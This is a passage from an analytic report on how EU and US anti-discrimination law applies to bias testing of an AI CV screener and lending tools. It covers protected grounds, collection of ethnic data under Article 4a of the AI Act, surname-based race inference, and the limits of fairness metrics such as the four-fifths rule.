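| Religion | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Age | Yes, at any age | No | Yes, from 40 | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | No | Yes, as part of sex | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Marital status | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Familial status (having children under 18) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Income from public assistance | No | No | No | Yes | No |

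Some grounds protected in US law have no EU equivalent. A US lender may not discount an applicant's income because it comes from public assistance, but a European tool is unlikely to compare benefit recipients with wage earners, so the vendor would have to add that comparison. The vendor would also have to compare applicants with and without children, because US law protects families with children from being rejected by landlords. In the EU, a single mother rejected under a landlord's rule against children would probably have to argue that the rule puts women at a disadvantage.

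Comparisons by age need different settings for the EU and the US, even though both prohibit age discrimination at work. The US Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) that the federal age statute does not stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones. A 24-year-old in Munich can complain about a screener that prefers experienced applicants, but one in Chicago can't do so under the federal statute.

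State and national laws can add many protected characteristics. Illinois employment law also covers marital status, family responsibilities, citizenship status, and arrest and conviction records. Germany extends protection based on religion, disability, age and sexual identity to mass-market contracts and private insurance. A loan that depends on an individual credit check may not count as a mass-market contract, so a lender would need German legal advice.

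### The wider list in the EU Charter

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names, including social origin, genetic features, property and birth. Its main limit is that it binds the EU's own institutions, but member states only when they are implementing EU law, as Roy and Papadopoulos (2025) explain in *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*. The Court of Justice has also refused to add grounds to the employment directive. In *Kaltoft* (2014), a Danish childminder said that his employer had dismissed him for obesity. The Court held that EU law contains no general ban on obesity discrimination at work, though obesity can amount to a disability.

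The longer list still belongs in the vendor's risk file, because Article 9 of the AI Act covers fundamental rights in general. It also now matters in consumer lending. Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, forbids credit conditions that discriminate against legal residents on any Article 21 ground, unless objective criteria justify the difference. It is unclear how this will work for property, which is one of those grounds, because a credit score measures something very close to it.

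National law can also protect socio-economic status, such as wealth or class. Roy and Papadopoulos, relying on a 2019 survey, count ten member states that protect some form of it. France is one of them and Germany isn't, so a tool set up for Germany may omit a protected ground when it is used in France.

They also show how a comparison by sex can miss differences of wealth. Using a standard dataset of American incomes, they constrained a model to give women and men similar results within each occupation. The model still predicted the favourable outcome, an income above $50,000, for about 86% of women in the top 5% by capital gains and only 22% of other women. A strong link to wealth is unsurprising when the model is predicting income, so a CV screener would be a fairer test of their point.

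### Why ethnic categories do not match

Large US employers file an annual workforce report called the EEO-1, and American hiring tools now usually use its race and ethnicity categories. "White" traditionally includes people with origins in Europe, the Middle East or North Africa. In Munich, that category would combine applicants of Turkish descent, Polish immigrants, many Roma and most other Germans. Equal results for "White" and "Asian" applicants would therefore reveal little about the groups most likely to face ethnic discrimination there. Federal standards added a Middle Eastern or North African category in 2024, but it would not separate Poles or Roma from other "White" applicants.

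The American categories have also changed, as the EEOC (2026) recounts in a proposal to abolish the EEO-1 report. People with origins in the Indian subcontinent belonged to none of the minority groups in the first EEO-1, and in 1973 the instructions for a related government report counted them as white. Employers originally identified employees' race by looking at them, and self-identification became the preferred method only in 2005.

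The EEOC concludes that the racial categories are largely arbitrary, pointing out that they allow a comparison of Asian and white employees but not of Koreans and Indians. This is a good reason to add finer comparisons where the facts suggest a problem, but a weaker reason to make no comparisons at all. Perceived and self-reported race also measure different things. A recruiter reacts to the group an applicant seems to belong to, which may differ from the group the applicant would choose on a form.

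German official statistics rely on "migration background", which a person has if they or at least one parent was born without German citizenship. An Austrian engineer in Munich therefore has a migration background. A Black German whose grandparents immigrated may not have one, and most members of Germany's long-established Sinti and Roma minority do not.

Migration background is also distinct from ethnic origin, which is the legal ground. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender had demanded extra identification from a customer because he was born in Bosnia. The Court of Justice held that country of birth alone does not establish someone's ethnic origin. The vendor could investigate further if it found a gap by migration background, but a claimant would need more than that gap to show discrimination based on ethnic origin.

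Roma identity is harder to record, because many Roma have good historical reasons not to tell an institution about it. *CHEZ* (2015) shows that a court can assess discrimination without such records. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters at least six metres high in a mostly Roma district, but within easy reach elsewhere. The Court of Justice accepted that this could be discrimination by ethnic origin, even against a shopkeeper who was not Roma. A screener that marked down addresses in such a district could raise the same issue, even if nobody knew which applicants were Roma.

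An item about "race" should therefore name the legal ground and leave the categories to local users. The same applies even to gender, since German law recognises a third entry besides male and female, while in 2025 the EEOC withdrew the option to report employees as non-binary, according to Morgan Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026).

### Groups that combine two grounds

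Suppose 400 people apply, 100 from each of four groups, and the screener selects 30 white women, 30 Black men, 20 white men and 20 Black women. The selection rate is 25% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants alike. Separate reports by race and by sex would therefore show no disparity, although Black women are selected at only two-thirds the rate of white women.

EU law gives limited protection against a disparity that appears only when two characteristics, such as age and sexual orientation, are combined. David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, wanted his pension scheme to provide a survivor's pension for his male partner. The scheme did so only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Parris turned 60 in 2006, but Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, so no gay employee born before 1951 could have met the condition.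 In *Parris* (C-443/15, 2016), the Court of Justice found no unlawful discrimination based on sexual orientation, because the rule was the same for everyone, and none based on age, because the directive permits age limits in occupational pensions. It then held that two grounds combined cannot establish discrimination if neither does so alone.

On that reasoning, a woman of Turkish origin in Germany would struggle to prove discrimination if the screener treated women overall no worse than men, and people of Turkish origin overall no worse than other people. The Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to transpose by 7 June 2026, has since recognised discrimination that combines sex with other grounds, but only for pay.

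American courts have been more receptive. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a federal appeals court held that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women fairly. That case concerned intentional discrimination, and the court has no jurisdiction over Illinois. The vendor should still run the combined comparison in both places because it may explain a complaint that the separate reports cannot, though it carries more legal weight in Illinois.

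### Collecting sensitive data under Article 4a

EU law generally forbids using special category data, which includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. So the vendor can compare women and men in Germany under the normal rules of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but it needs an exception to compare ethnic groups.

Article 4a of the amended AI Act allows providers and deployers of AI, whether high-risk or not, to use special category data only where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The article already applies, so providers can use it to prepare for the bias duties that start in December 2027. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the use be necessary. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the stricter test, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital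 Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that lawmakers restored it.

An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

| Condition | What it means for the CV screener |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively | Try the test without real ethnic data first, and keep the result |
| Technical limits on reuse, with up-to-date security and pseudonymisation | Store ethnic origin under a code, apart from the CV, where the ranking model cannot read it |
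| Strict, documented access controls | Give access to a few named testers and to no recruiters |
| No transmission to other parties, and no access by them | The employer keeps individual records and gives the vendor only group totals |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date before collecting anything |
| A written record of why the data was strictly necessary | Explain why other data could not reveal the bias |

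The ban on transmission is the most awkward condition when the vendor and employer are separate, because the employer has the applicants' data and the vendor has the testing skills. To avoid sending the data, the vendor could supply software for the employer to run. The text is unclear on whether a contractor working on the employer's instructions counts as another party.

The deletion rule does not suit California, which has a four-year retention rule. An employer there that deleted applicants' ethnic data as soon as it had fixed a problem could breach that rule and might lose its best evidence.

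The European Parliament and Council of the European Union base the Article 4a exception on the GDPR's provision for substantial public interests, and its six conditions apply in addition to the GDPR's other rules. An employer still needs an ordinary legal basis for the processing and must tell applicants about it. Article 4a does not oblige applicants to answer a question about ethnic origin.

It is less certain whether the exception covers a system's results after launch. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) read both the original Act and the proposed change as covering only training, validation and testing data, but they wrote before lawmakers settled the text. They may still be right about providers of high-risk systems, because Article 4a(1) ties the permission to the Act's duties on bias in data. Article 4a(2), which covers deployers, has no such link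 and refers to biases that may lead to unlawful discrimination. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests that the new article may offer a clearer route to testing outcomes in recruitment. On this reading, the employer in Munich has a firmer right than the vendor to check its shortlists by ethnic origin.

### What US law allows employers and lenders to ask

US law restricts demographic data only through several narrower rules. Title VII does not forbid employers to ask applicants their race, but if recruiters could see the answers, a rejected applicant could cite them as evidence of intent to discriminate. Employers therefore usually put the question on a separate voluntary form. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids most questions about disability before a job offer, so a criterion that requires results broken down by disability is difficult to apply to a CV screener in Illinois.

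Credit has the strictest rule on collecting this data. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, so that they can't use the answer. The 2026 change that removed the effects test did not lift this ban. A lender may ask as part of a self-test of its compliance if it tells applicants that they need not answer and that it is not allowed to hold an answer or a refusal against them.

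Mortgages are the main exception. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most mortgage lenders must collect and report applicants' ethnicity, race and sex, which a bank normally may not ask about on a car loan application. If someone who applies in person declines to answer, the lender must record its own impression from the person's appearance or surname.

On 21 July 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending its workforce reports. Greene (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the EEO-1 applies to companies with at least 100 employees and to federal contractors with at least 50. These employers report the sex, race and ethnicity of their employees in ten broad job categories. The EEOC (2026) estimates in a press release that all its workforce reports together cost employers almost $275 million a year.

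The EEOC mainly argues that the Constitution bars the government from making employers classify people by race without a specific allegation of discrimination. It also shares the Office of Legal Counsel's fear that employers will balance their workforces by race, and adds that an employer with balanced numbers may wrongly conclude that it has no discrimination problem. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports critics' warning that the EEOC would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination. The EEOC replies, correctly, that it can still demand records when it investigates a charge, but applicants whom software screens out seldom know enough to file one.

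This proposal matters less to the vendor than the dispute suggests, because the EEO-1 counts current employees and so never showed how a screener treated applicants. The duty to keep records on applicants comes from the Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC also wants to rescind. If both proposals succeed, an Illinois employer may have no general federal duty to record applicants' race and sex, but neither change would forbid it from doing so.

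Foley & Lardner's *EEOC Moves Forward with Proposal to End EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) advises that current reporting duties stand until the EEOC issues a final rule, so users should check whether it has. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, tells its members to keep collecting workforce data and notes that California, Illinois and Massachusetts have their own reporting rules.

### Inferring race from a surname and address

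A lender that is not allowed to ask about race can estimate it. The usual method in the US, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on surnames with the racial make-up of neighbourhoods. The CFPB has used it to examine car loans.

In a simplified example with invented figures, half the people with a certain surname are Black, so the odds that an applicant with that name is Black start at 1 to 1. Black Americans are four times as likely as other Americans to live in her neighbourhood, so her odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Another applicant has the same surname, but Black Americans are only a quarter as likely as other Americans to live in his neighbourhood, so his odds fall to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

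The multiplication assumes that, among people of the same race, surname has no connection with address. Even if that is true and the probabilities are right, the comparison can still be wrong. Suppose 500 applicants with this surname live in each neighbourhood, and the lender approves 110 from A and 140 from B. An analyst who counts everyone in A as Black and everyone in B as not Black gets the first row of the table. The other rows show two situations that would each produce these approvals.

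| | Black applicants approved | Other applicants approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's estimate | 22% | 28% | 0.79 |
| Truth, if the model treats Black applicants worse in both neighbourhoods | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Truth, if the model penalises everyone in neighbourhood A | 23.2% | 26.8% | 0.87 |

The estimated ratio is slightly below the four-fifths mark of 0.8, but the true ratio could be far below it or well above it. The analyst cannot tell which from surnames and addresses alone, and needs some applicants whose race is known, perhaps from the bank's mortgage records if the law allows that use. Errors about individuals add to the problem, for example when someone takes a spouse's surname.

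The method is even less suitable for Germany. The German census does not ask about ethnic origin, so no official table links it to surnames. A list of Turkish surnames would miss a Black applicant called Müller. Data protection law also covers inferred data. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian official's declaration of interests (C-184/20), the Court of Justice held that special category data includes information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact, such as a partner's name revealing someone's sexual orientation. Labelling applicants as Turkish by surname would probably need the same exception as asking them about their ethnic origin.

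One advantage of a surname is that the vendor can test its effect directly without using any real applicant's data. If the vendor suspects that a screener reacts to Turkish names, it can submit identical invented CVs under Turkish and German names.

### Voluntary surveys and secure computation

The simplest alternative is to ask applicants and let them decline, but those who answer may be unrepresentative. Suppose a German employer interviews 40 of 200 applicants of Turkish origin (20%) and 240 of the other 800 (30%). It then surveys all the applicants, and 30% of the rejected applicants of Turkish origin answer, compared with 60% of everyone else. The responses include 24 interviewed and 48 rejected applicants of Turkish origin, so their interview rate appears to be 33%. The rate for the others still appears to be 30%, so the disparity is reversed in the survey data.

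Consent is another difficulty in the EU. He et al. explain that an employer generally cannot rely on consent from job applicants, because applicants may fear the consequences of refusing. They propose having an independent organisation ask for the data and using secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data.

Applicants can enter details such as their ethnic group on a page run by the independent organisation. Suppose the system stores one applicant's ethnic group as the number 3. It picks a random number, such as 58, splits the 3 into shares of 61 for the employer and −58 for the independent organisation, and deletes the original. Each share looks random by itself, but together they add up to 3. The two parties then run a program that combines the shares, in encrypted form, with the employer's records of who advanced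 and reveals only totals for each group. People who decline get dummy shares, so the employer can't tell who took part.

He and colleagues tested the calculation at InfoJobs, a large Spanish job platform. The test covered 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates between January and June 2024 and took about 46 minutes. In a separate check on synthetic data, the results matched an ordinary calculation almost exactly. Building the InfoJobs version took a data scientist about five months, with help from colleagues.

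The test shows that the computation is fast enough for a large employer, but it did not try the harder parts of the method. InfoJobs simulated the independent organisation itself and used only age and gender, which candidates had already given voluntarily and which the GDPR does not treat as special category data. The system has not yet shown how many applicants would disclose their ethnic origin to an outside organisation. The method also fails to protect applicants if the two parties secretly combine their shares of the data.

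Timing the request is also difficult. He and colleagues want applicants to be asked only after they know the outcome, so that their consent is free, but the outcome can affect who answers, as in the survey example. They propose statistical corrections for this and accept that the effect of outcomes on willingness to answer is an open question.

An employer in Illinois may lawfully hold the data itself, so it has less need for this system. It would also have to change the InfoJobs age groups, which divide candidates at 27 and 37, because federal age protection starts at 40. Secure computation is still useful in the US when organisations don't want to show each other their records. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses it to compare pay across employers.

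### "Report results by race and gender" in four settings

| Setting | Transfer outcome | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring in Germany | By gender, applies with changed settings; by race, unlawful to apply as written if the tool expects routine collection from every applicant | Ordinary records for gender; ethnic origin only under Article 4a or valid consent, in locally relevant categories |
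| Hiring in Illinois | Applies with changed settings | A voluntary form that recruiters cannot see, with US categories |
| Car loans in the US | Useful only as internal evidence, unless a court restores the effects test | Inference, or a self-test that meets Regulation B; no question on the ordinary application form |
| Mortgages in the US | Applies with changed settings | The race, ethnicity and sex data that the lender already has to collect |

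## Choosing the measure and the pass mark

Once the vendor has its groups and data, its staff must decide what to calculate and how large a gap between groups should worry them. Two reasonable measures can give opposite results for the same applicants because they relate to different legal questions. Neither EU nor US law has a single statistic that settles whether a screener discriminates.

### Five measures and their legal uses

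The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable outcome, which for the CV screener is an interview. The impact ratio compares one group's rate with that of the best-placed group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

In US employment law, the ratio is a rough guide to whether a gap is large enough to investigate. It ignores the number of applicants, so it can't distinguish a pattern from bad luck. A two-proportion significance test can help with that. If p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates of two groups, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the rate for both groups together, then:

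z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The expression after the division sign is the size of the gap that chance typically produces. If the screener were equally likely to select a man or a woman, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, the usual cut-off for significance. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court indicated that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a doubtful explanation. The test therefore helps show a real disparity, which is the first step of a disparate-impact claim.

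The true positive rate covers only qualified applicants:

true positive rate = qualified applicants selected ÷ all qualified applicants in the group

The gap between two groups' true positive rates is relevant to the employer's justification. An employer that defends the screener as a way to find qualified people has a weaker case if the screener overlooks a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. But measuring this gap requires establishing who was qualified. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, warn that measures of this kind can perpetuate bias in the records they rely on. If "qualified" means that a recruiter invited the person last year, the vendor is testing its model against the recruiters' past preferences.

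Conditional demographic disparity compares people who share a relevant attribute, such as the job they applied for. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, recommend it as standard evidence in EU cases about automated systems. Among applicants with the chosen attribute, they calculate:

A = women selected ÷ everyone selected

D = women rejected ÷ everyone rejected

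There is a disparity if D is greater than A, which happens exactly when these women have a lower selection rate than men with the same attribute. The measure can help show whether women did worse than men in a similar situation and, in a US case, whether the screener or something else caused the gap.

### One set of applicants, several answers

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply to a large employer, and the screener selects 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 25%, so the impact ratio is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 2.1 percentage points in groups of this size. The actual gap is 5 points, which gives a z of about 2.35 and is significant at the 5% level. A tool that uses only the ratio would therefore pass a screener that a significance test would flag.

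The table splits the same applicants by job type and then narrows them to those who were qualified. We assume that experienced recruiters judged every CV without seeing names or the screener's scores.

| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 200 of 800 (25%) | 0.83 |
| Technical jobs | 210 of 600 (35%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 1.00 |
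| Other jobs | 90 of 400 (22.5%) | 130 of 600 (21.7%) | 0.96 |
| Qualified applicants, all jobs | 280 of 400 (70%) | 180 of 320 (56.3%) | 0.80 |

Within each job type, the gap nearly disappears. Three-quarters of the women applied for non-technical jobs, where the screener selects a smaller share of both men and women. Conditional demographic disparity shows the same pattern. Overall, women are 40% of those selected and 46% of those rejected. For technical jobs they are 25% of both groups, and for non-technical jobs they are 59% of those selected and 60% of those rejected.

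Graduate admissions at Berkeley, the subject of a 1975 study that Wachter and colleagues rework, followed this pattern. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes. In the data for six departments, women were 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected. Adjusted for department, the figures were 42% and 40%, a slight advantage for women.

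Whether the employer may rely on such an adjustment depends on how applicants came to be in each category. Splitting the results by job type is a good answer to the complaint that the screener disfavours women if they freely chose the other jobs, but a poor one if the vendor's own software suggested those jobs to them. The choice of adjustment matters even more when it involves an attribute that the screener itself rewards. If the screener prefers uninterrupted employment, as in the earlier example, comparing only men and women with equally unbroken careers could make the gap disappear, even though a rejected woman would be challenging that preference.

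The gap reappears among qualified applicants, where the screener selects 70% of the men and 56% of the women (z of about 3.8). If it selected qualified women at the same rate as qualified men, 44 more women would get interviews. The employer cannot explain the gap by saying that fewer women were suitable, since 40% of each sex were qualified.

This comparison also has a weakness, because it combines the two job types again. The next table shows two situations that would both produce the totals above. In situation 1, 40% of the women who applied for each job type were qualified, the same as for the men. In situation 2, 60% of the women who applied for technical jobs were qualified, compared with a third of the women who applied for the other job type.

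| Qualified applicants selected | Men | Women, situation 1 | Women, situation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical jobs | 198 of 240 (82.5%) | 66 of 80 (82.5%) | 66 of 120 (55%) |
| Other jobs | 82 of 160 (51%) | 114 of 240 (47.5%) | 114 of 200 (57%) |
| All jobs | 280 of 400 (70%) | 180 of 320 (56%) | 180 of 320 (56%) |

In situation 1, job type explains most of the gap among qualified applicants too. In situation 2, the screener has a serious problem because it selects 35% of both men and women for technical jobs even though the women who applied were better qualified. The vendor can tell these situations apart only by splitting the applicants by job type and qualification at once, which few tools require.

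A screener can also fail the four-fifths rule without making any errors. If 40% of men and 30% of women were qualified, a screener that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would have an impact ratio of 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold. An employer could defend that result, provided the standard for "qualified" was related to the job.

### Small samples and very large ones

A smaller employer has 20 male and 10 female applicants, and the screener selects 10 men and 3 women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.6, far below four-fifths, but z is about 1.0. If the screener picked 13 of these 30 people at random, it would pick three women or fewer about a quarter of the time. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.8.

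This result doesn't show that the screener is unbiased either, because with so few applicants even a strong bias could fail to reach statistical significance. The vendor could combine results from many similar vacancies, but it would have to compare men and women within each vacancy first. Otherwise, differences between the jobs could create a false gap or hide a real one.

Very large samples create the reverse problem. If a screener selected 30% of 100,000 men and 29.5% of 100,000 women, z would be about 2.4, although the ratio would be 0.98. Wachter and colleagues compare this with medicine, where a drug's effect can be statistically significant but too small to matter to a patient. They therefore prefer measures of a gap's size to tests of its significance. A vendor needs both, because a measured gap may be due to chance.

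### Where the four-fifths rule came from

The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, the Labor Department and the Justice Department adopted the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which the EEOC now proposes to rescind. Employers could use the rule to see when these agencies would generally treat a gap as evidence of adverse impact. It suited agencies that had few investigators and many employers to oversee, because anyone can calculate the ratio from four numbers.

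The Guidelines allow for both examples above. A smaller gap can still be adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, as it might be for the 1,800 applicants. A larger gap may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, as with the 30 applicants. Most software versions of the rule omit these exceptions.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that breaching the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. An employer with a ratio of 0.83 can still be liable, because courts give more weight to significance tests. Even at a ratio of 0.6, the claimant must connect the gap to a practice, which the employer may then justify.

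The parties must first agree on whom to compare. Watkins and colleagues consider a claim that women are underrepresented among firefighters in Brooklyn, and ask whether the right comparison is with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City, where the fire department recruits. Some claims have failed because the claimant chose too broad a population. For a CV screener, the obvious comparison group is usually the people who applied, though this leaves out anyone the job advertisement deterred.

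Watkins and colleagues go too far when they call the ratio irrelevant to a court's finding. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court noted that minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, well below the EEOC's 80% standard. It treated those results as enough to start a disparate-impact case, but not enough to justify throwing out the exam. Courts can therefore consider the ratio as evidence, but it is not the legal test.

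### How the rule became a software setting

Computer scientists changed the rule when they turned it into a formula. Watkins and colleagues trace the usual version to a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and colleagues, which defined disparate impact as a ratio of 0.8 or less. Under the rule, a low ratio is a sign that an agency might investigate, but the paper made it the definition of the legal wrong. The formula also compared only two groups and applied to any yes-or-no decision, whereas the rule covers employment.

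The last change is to the denominator. The Guidelines divide by the highest group's selection rate, but Feldman's formula divides by the majority's. Suppose a screener selects 25% of 1,000 men and 35% of 800 women. Software that treats men as the majority would calculate 35 ÷ 25 = 1.4 and report no problem. Under the Guidelines, the men's ratio is 25 ÷ 35, or 0.71, which is below the pass mark.

In February 2022, Watkins and colleagues checked seven fairness toolkits and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. Aequitas, an open-source toolkit, also applied a band of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, including false positive rates, although no agency had adopted it for those. The documentation for Audit-AI, from the hiring company pymetrics, called four-fifths "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Two of the commercial products were for finance, where the four-fifths rule has no official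 role.

The researchers counted at least 600,000 downloads of these toolkits, but that figure overstates the spread of the threshold. More than half the downloads were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, the one toolkit that suggested no threshold. The three others with public counts had about 284,000 downloads in total, and a download is not the same as a user. Still, people may use the threshold even if their toolkit doesn't suggest it. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn and, finding none, took 80% from IBM's toolkit.

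The vendor should therefore check the default settings of any fairness software it uses. A pass in the dashboard may mean only that a ratio is above 0.8, with the majority group in the denominator and no significance test.

### "Particular disadvantage" in EU law

No EU directive sets a numerical threshold for the "particular disadvantage" that a claim of indirect discrimination requires. The Court of Justice came closest to prescribing a method in *Seymour-Smith* (C-167/97, 1999). The case concerned a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez, who had lost their jobs after about 15 months, argued that fewer women than men could meet the requirement.

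According to the European Court of Justice's *The Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Indirect Discrimination* (1999), the best approach is to compare the proportions of men who can and cannot satisfy the rule with the same proportions for women. The national court must then judge whether the statistics are valid, how large the disparity is and how long it has lasted. The judgment distinguishes figures that are significant from those that reflect "purely fortuitous or short-term phenomena", which allows a significance test without requiring one.

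The same workforce can fall above or below the four-fifths mark, depending on whether the ratio compares the workers who meet a rule or those who don't. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, Ex Parte Seymour-Smith and Another*, the English court records that 77.4% of male workers and 68.9% of female workers had at least two years' service in 1985. Dividing the women's figure by the men's gives 0.89, which is above four-fifths. The women's lawyer wanted the court to compare those who could not meet the two-year rule, who were 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women. Dividing the men's figure by the women's then gives 0.73, which is below four-fifths.

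The judges disagreed about whether the gap was large enough. According to the House of Lords judgment on BAILII, the Divisional Court was not satisfied that the women's proportion was "considerably smaller", but the Court of Appeal found for the women under the equal treatment directive. The Court of Justice doubted that the 1985 figures showed a considerable difference, but said a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted. When the case returned to the House of Lords in 2000, a majority found the disparity sufficient because it had lasted for years, but accepted the government's justification for the rule. A court applying EU law therefore required a justification for a gap that would pass the four-fifths rule.

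In *CHEZ* (C-83/14, 2015), the case about electricity meters in a mostly Roma district, the Bulgarian court asked whether a "particular" disadvantage must be serious and obvious. The Court of Justice answered that it need not be (judgment reproduced in Open Society Justice Initiative, 2018). "Particular" means that the practice disadvantages people of one ethnic origin in particular. The company had put meters out of reach only in districts where most residents were Roma, and the Court concluded, without needing a ratio, that the practice was liable to affect Roma people in "considerably greater proportions".

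Some EU cases contain percentages, but Wachter and colleagues show that these often describe who makes up the disadvantaged group. In *Moreno*, for example, the Court found a disadvantage where at least 80% of the affected part-time workers were women. In two other cases on part-time work, the figures were 87% and 87.9%. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, suggested in *Nolte* that 60% would probably not be enough. The 80% in *Moreno* is unrelated to the American four-fifths rule, though a tool writer could easily confuse them.

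Such percentages work fairly well for women and men, who are present in similar numbers, but badly for minorities. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a British employer that refuses to hire men with beards. The rule could exclude every practising Sikh man, yet Sikhs would be only about 2% of the men it excludes. A test that required a Sikh majority among the excluded men would miss the disadvantage. The comparison recommended in *Seymour-Smith*, between the proportions of Sikh men and other men who can meet the rule, would reveal it.

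The figures must also cover the same population as the contested rule. The Court of Justice rejected statistics on part-time work in Berlin because the rule applied to all of Germany. Results pooled from all of a vendor's customers may likewise be weak evidence about one employer in Munich, especially if that employer has set its own cut-off score.

### Whether fairness can be automated

Wachter and colleagues infer from this case law that courts decide case by case which groups to compare, how far the contested rule reaches, how serious the harm is and what evidence to admit, with regard to local history and politics. They call this approach "contextual equality". Automated tests need fixed answers to the same questions. If developers supply the answers, they take over decisions that belong to courts and legislators, and they can choose whichever metric favours their product. The researchers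 conclude that automating fairness in Europe may be impossible, and that nobody should try to automate the verdict.

They also see a weakness in leaving everything to judges. Courts have often relied on common sense, which works when anyone can see whom a rule will affect, as with a ban on beards. But a rejected applicant usually doesn't know that a model lowered her score or how it scored other people. Wachter and colleagues therefore want systems to produce figures on conditional demographic disparity as an "early warning system", and courts to interpret them.

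An organisation still needs a fixed measure for screening. A vendor with 500 customers cannot hold a legal inquiry into each vacancy, so its staff need a rule for deciding which results to look at first. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require providers of recruitment systems to test them against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. The 2020 article predates that requirement, which a provider could not meet by saying only that the right measure depends on the context.

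This reply is right about screening but does not answer most of the argument. Wachter and colleagues object to using a threshold to decide whether discrimination has occurred. A threshold used only to prompt an investigation leaves that decision to the courts. Limiting a threshold to that use is difficult, because the four-fifths rule also began as a way to choose cases, and within four decades software was presenting it as the law.

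Wachter and colleagues propose conditional demographic disparity as an early warning system, but they deliberately don't say what level should trigger a warning. Someone also has to choose which attributes to hold constant, and that choice can decide the result, as the example of uninterrupted employment shows. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that this choice depends on context and that testing every possible combination would produce false alarms. They leave the final choice to the courts, but the vendor has to choose before any court is involved.

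The difference between a group's share of the people selected and its share of those rejected can also hide a disparity when the group is small. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are of Turkish origin, and the screener selects 15% of them and 30% of everyone else. They are 0.5% of the people selected and 1.2% of those rejected, a difference of only 0.7 percentage points, though their chance of an interview is half that of other applicants. The second share is more than double the first, but a dashboard that subtracts them will not make this obvious, so the vendor should report selection rates for each attribute alongside the shares.

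The best arrangement for the vendor is probably a fixed procedure with no automatic verdict. Before seeing any results, its staff would write down the groups, the attributes to hold constant and the level that triggers an inquiry. They would then record the reasons for any gap they found. This makes it harder for the vendor to pick a flattering metric afterwards, a practice Wachter and colleagues fear, and still leaves the legal judgment to people.

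### More than two groups or outcomes

The formulas so far compare two groups and treat every decision as yes or no, but screeners often sort applicants into several categories, such as interview, reserve list and rejection. Suppose a screener interviews 30% of men, puts 30% on the reserve list and rejects 40%, while for women the figures are 30%, 10% and 60%. A tool that compares only interviews would report a perfect ratio of 1.0, even though women are a third as likely as men to be on the reserve list if an interviewee drops out.

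Grazioso and colleagues propose measures for such cases. For demographic parity, which requires equal rates across groups, they calculate each group's rate for every outcome and report the largest difference between any two groups. In the example, the largest difference is 20 percentage points, for both the reserve list and rejection. They also extend conditional demographic parity by repeating the comparison within each category of an attribute such as job type. A third measure compares each kind of error separately, such as wrongly rejecting a strong candidate or wrongly putting her on the reserve list.

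Researchers trained models on two public datasets, one on American incomes and one on student dropout, to see how much disparity a yes-or-no simplification hides. With the income data divided into three outcomes, the largest difference between women and men was 32 percentage points. It fell to about 2 points when they retrained the model to separate only people with low income and low education from everyone else. Across their tests, this simplification understated disparities by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and sometimes overstated them.

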